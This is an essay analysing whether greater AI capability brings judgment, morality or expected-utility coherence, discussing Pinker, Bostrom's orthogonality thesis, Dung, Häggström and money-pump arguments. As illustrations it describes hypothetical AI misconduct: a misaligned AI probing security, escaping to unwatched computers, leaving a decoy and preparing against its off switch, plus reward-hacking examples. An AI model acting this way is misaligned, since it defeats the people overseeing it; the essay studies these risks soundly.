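# Does greater capability bring rationality and good judgment? An assumption in arguments about AI risk

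## The two inferences and the terms they depend on

Researchers and philosophers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, would behave. A long-standing worry is misalignment. The system might pursue a goal that its makers never intended and, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes the concern, pursue it with superhuman competence. Optimists reply that anything so intelligent would be too sensible, or too wise, to act badly. Pessimists expect a machine that follows its goal more consistently than any human could. Both camps infer some other trait of mind from capability, meaning how well a system performs across tasks, as shown by tests and practical use.

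The optimist's argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human being.
2. An agent that capable would also have good judgment, or would know what is morally right and care about it.
3. An agent with that judgment or that concern would not do people grave harm.
4. So a superintelligent AI would not do people grave harm.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a version of it in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. In his view, a system that single-mindedly made paperclips, and turned people into paperclips to do so, would be "artificially stupid". The forum essay *The Superwisdom Thesis* goes much further, treating reasoning and evaluation as products of the same pattern recognition, so that a superintelligence would be "inherently wise".

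The pessimist's argument has the same shape.

1. A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human being.
2. An agent that capable would also be coherent, to the point of acting as a maximizer of expected utility (a term defined below).
3. A coherent maximizer whose goal departs even slightly from human interests would take extreme measures to reach it, and would be capable enough to succeed.
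4. So a superintelligent AI would be disastrous unless its makers got its goal almost exactly right.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted on the website Self-Aware Systems in 2007 that self-improving systems would try to "approximate rational economic behavior". The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who doubts the argument, calls what it assumes "supercoherence", meaning behavior much more coherent than that of any person or human institution.

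Neither conclusion follows from capability alone. The optimist has to add that capability brings judgment or moral concern, and the pessimist that it brings coherence. The optimistic inference is the step from "very capable" to "sensible or good enough to act well", and the pessimistic inference is the step from "very capable" to "a coherent maximizer of expected utility". People often make such steps without noticing. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, writing in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, observes that we assume intelligence and rationality go together. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that a more intelligent AI would be a more moral one. The word "smart" adds to the confusion because it covers at least eight different things.

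### What "smart" can mean

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and tells it to raise output. The AI is very capable. It forecasts demand, writes control software, diagnoses a failing bearing from its sound and negotiates with suppliers, all as well as the best human specialists. What it does with the factory still depends on its other traits.

**Psychometric intelligence** is what human intelligence tests measure, chiefly reasoning, memory and knowledge. The modern Stanford-Binet test, for instance, covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. People who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. An IQ score places a person relative to a population with an average of 100, so it is hard to apply to machines. The factory AI could lack this trait entirely,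 failing a simple pattern puzzle but finding excellent schedules by brute-force search. If it did well on the whole test, the company would still know little about how it makes decisions. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, complain that both laypeople and scientists treat IQ tests as tests of good thinking, although the items look nothing like measures of decision making.

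Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs and software equally well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

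The agent is π, and E is a set of computable environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. The agent's score is its average success, weighted toward simpler environments. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, a step that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects, though it supports the link between intelligence and decision making. A factory AI with a long list of tested skills could still score poorly. It might run the plant well as long as the plant resembled the ones in its training data, but fail when the company switched to a new product.

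Definitions of this kind can settle the argument before it starts. The highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximize expected reward. Extrapolating intelligence in their sense to its limit therefore leads to the pessimist's maximizer, though a real system could score well and still waste a good deal of effort. Older definitions instead include good judgment or rational thought. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, held that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgment, or good sense, and David Wechsler's definition included the ability to think rationally. In Binet's sense, an intelligent machine has good judgment by definition. But then nobody can tell from a machine's performance on tasks whether it is intelligent, and not calling it intelligent does not make it any less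 capable.

**Instrumental rationality** is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever they are. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Instrumental rationality differs from capability because an agent can have a skill and fail to apply it. Asked in a test which machine limits output, the factory AI correctly names the packing line. But when it runs the plant, it spends its budget on faster presses, and half-finished goods pile up at the packing line.

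**Epistemic rationality** is holding beliefs that fit the evidence, with as much confidence as the evidence supports. In Visser (2009), *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, Stanovich follows the psychologist Ken Manktelow in saying that epistemic rationality concerns what is true and instrumental rationality concerns what to do. Suppose output jumps in the week after the AI changes the lubricant. An easy batch of parts went through that same week, but the AI becomes certain that the lubricant caused the jump and orders a ten-year supply. The purchase makes sense given that belief, but the evidence doesn't justify the AI's certainty.

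**Coherence** is consistency among an agent's preferences and choices. In the strict sense, the one that matters to the pessimist, it means enough consistency for a single utility function to describe them all. A utility function gives every outcome a number that stands for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(a, s)$$

where P(s) is the probability the agent gives to each way the world might be, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if it does *a* and the world is that way. An expected-utility maximizer acts as if it scored every outcome and picked the act with the highest total. It need not do any such arithmetic inside. Economists and philosophers have worked out the exact conditions, or axioms, that an agent's preferences must meet for this description to fit.

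Now suppose the factory AI's preferences are incoherent. It prefers layout B to layout A, layout C to layout B, and layout A to layout C, each time strongly enough to pay $10,000 for the changeover. After approving three changes, it has its original layout and $30,000 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The best-known argument for the pessimistic inference relies on examples like this. According to Harris's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Adam Bales, the argument is that AI will avoid exploitation and that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility. But coherence puts almost no limit on what an agent wants. An AI that consistently ran the factory to make as many left-hand gloves as possible would be coherent.

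Hägele and colleagues measure a different kind of inconsistency. They give a model the same problem many times and split its error into two parts, so that error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. **Error-incoherence** is variance divided by total error, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the factory AI drew up the same bad schedule on all thirty attempts, its error-incoherence would be 0. If its average answer were right but each attempt was wrong in a different way, its error-incoherence would be 1. An AI can have low error-incoherence without being coherent in the strict sense. For example, an AI that went round the three layouts in the same order every time would have circular preferences, but its mistakes would show no variance.

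**Good judgment** is weighing evidence, risks and aims sensibly in unclear situations, and it includes knowing when to stop or ask. Without it, the factory AI might put off all maintenance and fill three warehouses with goods that nobody has ordered, because it was told to increase output. A decent human manager would have checked with someone. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives a gentler example, of an adult playing chess with a small child. The adult may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game and let the child win, or may leave the board because something more important has come up.

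Malcolm Gladwell described certain patients with brain damage as perfectly rational people who lack judgment. In the interview with Visser, Stanovich answers that someone who lacks judgment cannot be rational. That is reasonable on Stanovich's usage, in which rationality includes adopting appropriate goals. On the narrower definition, which concerns only means, an agent can be rational and still have bad judgment. Overfilling the warehouses is terrible judgment in either case, but it is instrumentally rational if the factory AI's overriding goal is output, and irrational if its goals match the company's.

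Morality also has two parts, which Myers and Everett call moral competence and moral motivation. Competence, or **moral knowledge**, includes understanding moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why something is wrong. **Moral motivation** is being moved to avoid harm, help others and treat them fairly. If the cheapest way to raise a factory's output were to vent solvent fumes over the houses next door, an AI without moral knowledge might predict exactly when the neighbors would start coughing but not recognize this as a wrong done to them. An AI with moral knowledge but no moral motivation could write a faultless ethical review of the venting and then vent the fumes anyway.

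That last case need not be a malfunction. Dung explains why in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, using the idea of **final goals**, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Money is not a final goal for most people, because they want it for what it buys. If output is the AI's only final goal, learning that the venting is wrong usually gives it no reason to change that goal, because changing it would mean less output. The general form of this idea is Bostrom's **orthogonality thesis**, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

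### What each side needs

The optimist and the pessimist rely on different traits. The optimist needs the machine to have good judgment or moral motivation. Moral knowledge alone is not enough, as the solvent case shows, and neither is coherence, since the glove-maker is very coherent. The pessimist needs only coherence, and can grant that the machine knows a great deal of moral philosophy.

Evidence against one inference may therefore leave the other untouched. If very capable agents turned out to have erratic preferences, the pessimist would lose a premise, but the optimist could still hope that the agents were kind. Evidence that they had poor judgment would undermine the optimist's argument without affecting the pessimist's. Some evidence would count against both, since an agent that keeps paying to end up where it started is hardly weighing its aims sensibly. Nor would the failure of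 either inference settle whether AI is dangerous. An incoherent AI in charge of a chemical plant could still kill people by accident, and an AI that does not become good merely by becoming capable might become good through good training.

Psychologists call it a **dissociation** when a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The two abilities may still be correlated, just as taller people weigh more on average although many tall people are light. A loose correlation would support a forecast that more capable systems will tend to have better judgment or be more coherent, but it would not support a guarantee about any particular system, which the arguments as written above need.

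People bring human psychology into the dispute because humans are the general intelligences that science has studied longest, and because both camps already argue from them. Dung credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the optimist's observation that few great scientists supported Nazism. Against the pessimists, Sohl-Dickstein points out that the cleverest animals on the planet pursue shifting and inconsistent goals. How far such comparisons apply to machines is also disputed, since Bostrom holds that all human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds.

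## The argument that a superintelligence would be too sensible or too wise to act badly

Two arguments support the step from "very capable" to "sensible or good enough to act well". The common-sense argument is that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would surely understand what its makers wanted. The moral argument is that a greater mind would discover what is right and be moved by it. People easily confuse the two because both make the paperclip machine look absurd, but only the moral argument depends on there being moral truths.

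### Common sense

In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 essay in Popular Science, Pinker argues that many stories about AI disasters are "self-refuting". In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. These scenarios require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but would still "wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". For Pinker, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so engineers could hardly forget to install these abilities.

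The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also accuses people who worry about AI risk of contradicting themselves. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. In the models' paraphrase, Andreessen complains that the doomsayers imagine systems able to destroy the world yet prone to "code bugs or blind rule-following". He reasons that an argument that contradicts itself cannot be sound science, and so dismisses the whole worry as speculation.

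Put as premises, the common-sense argument is short.

1. In the feared scenarios, the AI does harm because it misunderstands what people want.
2. An AI capable enough to overpower humanity would understand what people want at least as well as people do.
3. So the feared scenarios will not happen.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since today's language models already know what "kill the light" means. Premise 1 is the weak one, because it fits the genie stories but not the scenario that worries most pessimists. Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen's premises with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who appeared on the same podcast. In Yudkowsky's account, a misaligned AI looks for holes in the security around it. It prefers breaking out to asking anyone for help, because asking is slow and might alert people. It moves to computers that nobody watches closely and leaves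 a decoy behind. Each of these steps requires a good understanding of people, and none involves a misread instruction.

The usual reply to the common-sense argument is therefore that an AI could understand what people meant without caring about it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this reply to the claim that a smart enough AI "would know what we wanted it to do". The AI would know, but it would not do it unless its aims matched human values. Suppose its only objective is to solve a mathematical conjecture. It may correctly predict that people would object to its taking over all their resources, but take them anyway because leaving them would make a solution less likely. The factory AI from the previous section could behave in the same way. If someone asked it whether the owners wanted three warehouses full of goods that nobody had ordered, it could correctly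 answer that they did not and still rent a fourth warehouse.

A machine can come to have an aim that nobody gave it. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted to stop his robot vacuum cleaner from bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner began driving backward. It had received no instruction that it could have misunderstood; its behavior was shaped by the reward, which did not punish collisions at the back. A much cleverer vacuum cleaner would know that its owner cared about the furniture, but it would still drive backward if the same reward fixed its goal.

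Pinker's remark about conflicting goals has the same problem, since skill at balancing goals only helps with goals the agent has. The passage in ArtsJournal calls the paperclip maker stupid for being "oblivious" to goals such as not turning human beings into paperclips. But the machine could know that billions of people have this goal and not share it. Pinker's criticism is also hard to reconcile with the distinction he draws between intelligence and goals elsewhere in the same essay: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He uses that distinction to argue that an AI would lack the urge to dominate, which humans owe to natural selection. This is a reasonable point against stories of power-hungry robots, but it is also very nearly the pessimist's premise, because if intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate people, it does not bring a wish to respect their intentions either.

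Pinker's separate claim about the engineers may well be the better half of the argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he repeats the two-part charge almost word for word and adds that prophets of doom underrate the norms and institutions that keep technology in check in open societies. However, this is a reason for confidence in people and has no bearing on how capability affects a machine's mind. Testing also doesn't get easier as the machine improves. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system smarter than any human would have thought of the off switch too, and would prepare for attempts to use it.

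In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of all the people. Mitchell thinks no such superintelligence could exist. In Mitchell's view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are not separate from reasoning, and any AI with general intelligence would temper its pursuit of a goal with the common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

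The distinction between understanding and caring does not refute Mitchell's argument, because she denies that a mind could have one without the other. But her evidence is limited. In Quanta she writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert goals. Those sciences have studied humans and other animals, all products of evolution. They can show how understanding and caring are connected in human minds, but that is far from showing that every capable mind must connect them in the same way. Mitchell concedes in the 2019 essay that she cannot prove this.

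Others have been less cautious. In 2025 *The Superwisdom Thesis* claimed that the separation of reasoning from evaluative wisdom "has never existed in genuine intelligence". In 2026 Alessandro Morari, in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, called the paperclip maximizer a "logical contradiction" on the ground that ethical thinking is part of intelligence, and concluded that failing to build a superintelligence is the greater danger. Morari relies partly on Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must deal with. The law gives a reason to expect that a machine managing a whole planet would have a very detailed model of the people on it. It doesn't give a reason to expect that the machine would care about them, since a good pest controller also has a detailed model of rats.

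### Moral insight

The second argument assumes that there are moral truths a superintelligence could discover. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about values. A mind that could work out calculus unaided might also work out that cruelty is wrong. But it could know this and still be cruel, so the argument also needs a premise linking moral knowledge to motivation.

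The mathematician Olle Häggström supplied one in 2018. In Dung's reconstruction, Häggström's argument combines three philosophical views.

1. Moral realism: there are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.
2. The denial of moral skepticism: those truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.
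4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström says he is highly skeptical about moral realism, and he calls the required package of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His package also includes cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. Still, the individual views have considerable support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41 percent toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent of these specialists would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others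 to reject internalism. The survey had no question about skepticism, which has few defenders.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the optimist would like. Many internalists hold only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can defeat the moral one, so a machine that was motivated to act morally might still not do so. Nor has anyone shown that the moral truth would suit us. *Against Coercion* acknowledges that an AI that was a real moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers liked them. Dung remarks that if human extinction turned out to be morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but it is not the reassurance people hope for from the claim that a superintelligence would be moral.

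Immanuel Kant's philosophy suggests one version of this argument. Kant held that an agent can work out through reason alone how it should treat others, so a fully rational being would be moral. If capability brought rationality, and rationality brought morality, each improvement in a machine's abilities would also improve its character. Both steps are doubtful. A machine might be very capable without being very rational. Kant's kind of rationality may also include so much morality that a machine could do brilliant physics without being at all rational in his sense. Even if reason ruled out some values as irrational, the remaining values would not have to be good.

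The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more empirical case in a 2020 paper that Dung quotes at length. Railton's hypothesis is that learning to respond properly to the facts that bear on what to believe and learning to respond properly to what matters ethically may depend on each other. A child who finds out why a friend is crying, for example, learns about both causes and kindness. Railton also points to psychopaths, whose trouble with morality comes with cognitive deficits. If the two kinds of learning do depend on each other, a machine with high general intelligence would have an ethical sense by default, one "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities. Railton's view is about what usually happens when a mind develops, and does not imply that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

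In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) takes Bostrom's extinction scenario seriously but suggests that a machine with complicated goals would have to learn them, and therefore reason about them, and that this reasoning might turn out to be ethical. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) points out that any such learner seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. On that view, the paperclip machine could find its goal wanting only if it had a standard higher than paperclips.

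### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard answer to both arguments. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A superb planner could, for example, have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

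The background to the thesis is David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is soup on the stove will go to the kitchen for it only if they want soup. If Hume was right, intelligence can give an agent any number of true beliefs, including beliefs about right and wrong, but the agent will still need a desire to act on them. That would refute what *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of the thesis from an online reading group, calls the motivating belief objection, which holds that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs and that those beliefs bring motives.

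Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, and Bostrom avoids depending on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire them. Its makers might also build a powerful system so alien that it contained nothing we could call a belief or a desire.

The possibility that it never acquires moral beliefs is the most interesting of these, and the least secure. We would expect a better planner to have truer beliefs, since plans based on false ones go wrong. But while the paperclip machine has to predict that people will be outraged when it takes their cars and then their bodies, this is a fact about people, and the machine can plan around it without ever forming a view on whether the outrage is justified. So a machine that must learn chemistry and psychology to plan well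 need not learn morality, even if moral truths exist.

Bostrom's argument also depends on his definition of intelligence. As the previous section explained, he means something close to instrumental rationality, and he avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday, though on the Tuesday itself he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He could book surgery without anesthetic for a Tuesday to avoid a sore arm on Wednesday, and pay someone in advance to strap him down because he knows he will lose his nerve. A Kantian may be right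 to call this man irrational, but that kind of irrationality does not make him a worse planner.

### Dung's two replies

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, against each form of the moral argument. Railton starts from a link between intelligence and moral thinking, as do Müller and Cannon, who stress that humans can reconsider their goals. Dung can accept this link because moral reasoning is an ability, so the thesis allows that a superintelligence might well be the best moral reasoner in the world. It might also be able to reconsider its goals, yet have no more motive to change them than the factory AI had to stop caring about output. Elsewhere Dung gives the example of a football player who wants his team to win but might join the other side if that goal changed.

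But people do seem to change their deepest goals, as when they lose their faith or give up a career to care for a parent. Dung has two answers. Humans' truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason their way out of. Or humans may revise their final goals by thinking, and machines would differ because training fixes their goals by a process that does not depend on their reasoning.

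This is a good reply to anyone who expects a finished superintelligence to look at its goal and see that it is silly. It works less well against Railton, whose claim is about how a machine acquires its goals. If a machine came to care about people while learning about them, its goals would already be partly moral by the time it was clever enough to protect those goals from change. It would then have the same reason as the football player to keep them, as it would if they were bad.

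Häggström's 2021 paper also risks arguing in a circle. It defends Bostrom's view partly by assuming that final goals can be stable, and Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" here. If the Tall Order were true, moral knowledge could change an agent's final goal no matter how useful the agent found it to keep that goal. Assuming that goals can be stable therefore doesn't answer an internalist, to whom Dung offers a separate reply.

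That reply begins with the amoralist, a familiar figure in debates about internalism. An example is a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives friends sound ethical advice, but feels no inclination to do what the papers recommend. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On one account, he uses "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong. On another, he lacks the concept. Dung argues that on both accounts internalists reach this verdict because his words do not move him, and that his intelligence is irrelevant to it. Internalism is a claim about when we may describe someone as making a moral judgment, and it does not predict what will happen inside a clever mind.

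Strong internalism does not rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting".

An optimist might answer that such a machine would lack some moral knowledge and so would not be a superintelligence. This reply seems to me to save one premise of Häggström's argument by giving up another. If moral knowledge requires caring about what is right, then being good at physics, strategy and predicting human behavior no longer guarantees moral knowledge, and premise 2 loses its support. If we weaken internalism so that a machine can know what is right without caring about it, we lose premise 3 instead. Refusing to call the machine a superintelligence would not remove the danger either, because, as Dung notes, an AI could plausibly overpower humanity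 by being superior in a few strategically important areas.

### "Could be bad" and "is likely to be bad"

These replies show that a very capable machine could have terrible goals, but not that it probably would. That possibility is enough to refute any guarantee that a superintelligence would behave well, though justifying a forecast of disaster would take much more.

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the possibility claim on its own. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and cannot survive a change in it. He therefore argues for the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must believe that there is some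 goal G that no efficient machine could have. They must also believe that a rich society with a million years and every incentive to design such a machine would fail, that no training could produce one, and that the society could not pursue G itself, however badly it wanted to.

All of this is very hard to believe in the case of paperclips. The example of the society proves a little less than the others, though, because a nation that made paperclips under threat of destruction would be doing it to survive. It would show that great ability can serve a strange goal, but not that it can have one as its final goal, although this distinction might not matter to the people killed to make the paperclips.

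Armstrong says that his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for machines that people could actually build, but do not prove it. Real designers will aim at a small part of the space of possible goals, and for them the thesis amounts to a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom likewise notes that "logically possible" does not mean "practically easy".

Dung's point about stability implies that if a machine acquires a bad final goal, it will usually keep it. Such a machine is therefore unlikely to reform, but we can't infer from this how likely engineers are to build one.

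To estimate how likely a superintelligence is to act badly, a pessimist has to say something about how goals arise in practice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. But most possible ways of piling up bricks do not make a house, and builders still build houses, so the share of dangerous objectives does not by itself show how likely engineers are to produce one. The engineer's job is harder than the builder's because a system's values are harder to inspect than a house. Petersen observes in the 2020 paper that it is unclear how to determine what a system values from its physical or computational structure.

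Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system practices a task and a reward function scores the results. Engineers can choose almost any reward function, and training will make the system good at earning the reward. Even large and sophisticated models learn to maximize something as simple as the score in a video game. Some find a loophole and move in circles indefinitely, collecting points with superhuman skill instead of playing the game as intended. These systems get their goal from the reward and their skill from practice, which makes them a small-scale example of the orthogonality thesis.

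This argument extends the thesis from what is logically possible to what engineers might build, but Dung acknowledges gaps in it. It treats the reward function as the system's final goal. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's broad abilities could be trained whatever reward was used, and if they could not, having those abilities would put some limits on its goals. Systems trained in other ways may need a different analysis, and some philosophers doubt that a system trained only to reproduce examples has goals at all. Dung concludes that there is "some reason to think" the thesis would hold for superintelligences produced by reinforcement learning. He adds that the risk of catastrophe becomes significant if a superintelligence is likely to be built and if giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and he calls both strong assumptions.

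### What the optimist can still hold

An optimist can give up the claim that capability brings goodness and make the weaker claim that language models acquire values along with knowledge, because they learn both from the same text. The models learn first from an enormous quantity of human writing. The novels, court reports and advice columns that teach a model how people behave also record what people admire and what disgusts them.

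Several of the arguments above still hold in this form. Mitchell thinks an AI's goals are much more likely to develop out of its "social and cultural upbringing" than to be inserted by anyone. Railton's idea that minds learn facts and values together would help explain why. *Against Coercion* describes a similar possibility that does not require objective moral truths, in which an AI adopts values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world. None of this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. An AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay remains possible, but perhaps nobody would get one by training a machine on a library of human writing. Bostrom's 2012 remark that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones also seems less obvious for a machine trained this way.

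Unlike the broader arguments, this claim depends on the method of training, so it does not apply to a machine trained in some other way. Even for language models, it faces the objection that defeated the common-sense argument: a model that can predict what a decent person would say may not itself care about decency. Such a model learns to write convincing saints and convincing murderers from the same novels. Makers of commercial models then train them further by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human feedback, and Dung's concerns about reward apply to that stage.

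Even if the upbringing worked, an AI might inherit bad goals from humans. Armstrong argues that people who knew how to build AI could give it any goal a human being has ever had. He stresses how wide this range is, listing firefighters and religious saints as well as serial killers and the many ordinary people who used to enjoy torture and executions as a public spectacle.

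## The argument that a superintelligence would maximize expected utility

Pessimists expect a machine to pursue whatever goals it picks up more consistently than any human could. Their reason comes from an economic theory of the 1940s, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how a rational agent chooses among risky options. Economists later found that real people often choose differently, but Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that the theory would describe machines much better than it describes people.

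Omohundro had in mind systems that understand their own workings and can change them. It is hard to show that a program with a complicated history must obey a list of axioms, so he argued instead that violating them wastes resources. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive around the bay in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing. Omohundro called this kind of weakness a vulnerability, and claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected-utility maximizer.

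Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembered a male bird that flew at its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours a day for a month, mistaking it for a rival. If such bumpers were everywhere, evolution would soon remove this weakness, but evolution only works on situations that actually arise. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them. Omohundro's paper of the same title therefore predicts that self-improving systems will converge on the design that von Neumann's economics describes. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, adds that they will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

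Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument less dependent on self-improvement. In his version, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the traveler takes taxis at $50 a ride, so each circuit costs $150. The traveler might notice the waste and stop. If it didn't, its programmers might step in, or a training process that rewards success might favor agents that stay where they are. None of these corrections requires any knowledge of decision theory, because the loss of $150 is enough to prompt them.

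The same reasoning applies to choices that aren't circular. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save a hundred patients, he could save more people with the same money. Once he can't save any more people by spending the money differently, he will choose as if he put a single price on a life (leaving aside options too big for his remaining budget), even if he would be horrified to name it. Yudkowsky describes this as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", which all show that an agent that doesn't defeat its own purposes acts as if it gave consistent values to the things it wants.

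### Axioms and money pumps

The expected utility of an act, defined in the first section, works like the expected value of a bet. If a bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility uses numbers for how much the agent wants each result instead of pounds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent's choices as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences between prospects satisfy four axioms. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

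- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
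- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give it B.

The theorem doesn't establish whether violating the axioms wastes money, or which agents satisfy them. Pessimists use money pumps to address both questions.

The simplest money pump relies on circular preferences, like the one that cost the factory AI $30,000 in the first section. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay $1 each time to trade A for C, C for B and B for A. It ends up with the A it started with and $3 less.

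A pump against independence uses a pattern that psychologists often find in people. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10 percent chance of $1 million or a 9 percent chance of $5 million, most prefer the 9 percent chance. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

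$$U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(\$5\text{m})$$

while the second requires 0.09 U($5m) > 0.1 U($1m), which means

$$U(\$1\text{m}) < 0.9\,U(\$5\text{m})$$

Arbital turns this into a money pump with a switch and two dice. The switch starts at the 10 percent chance of $1 million, and the player pays a cent to move it to the 9 percent chance of $5 million. The first die then eliminates the player nine times out of ten. A player who survives now has a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and pays another cent to move the switch back. The player therefore loses one cent if eliminated and two cents otherwise, and would have avoided the loss by leaving the switch alone.

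A player who looked ahead would foresee the second payment and might refuse to make the first. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents who know every trade in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* goes through them axiom by axiom.

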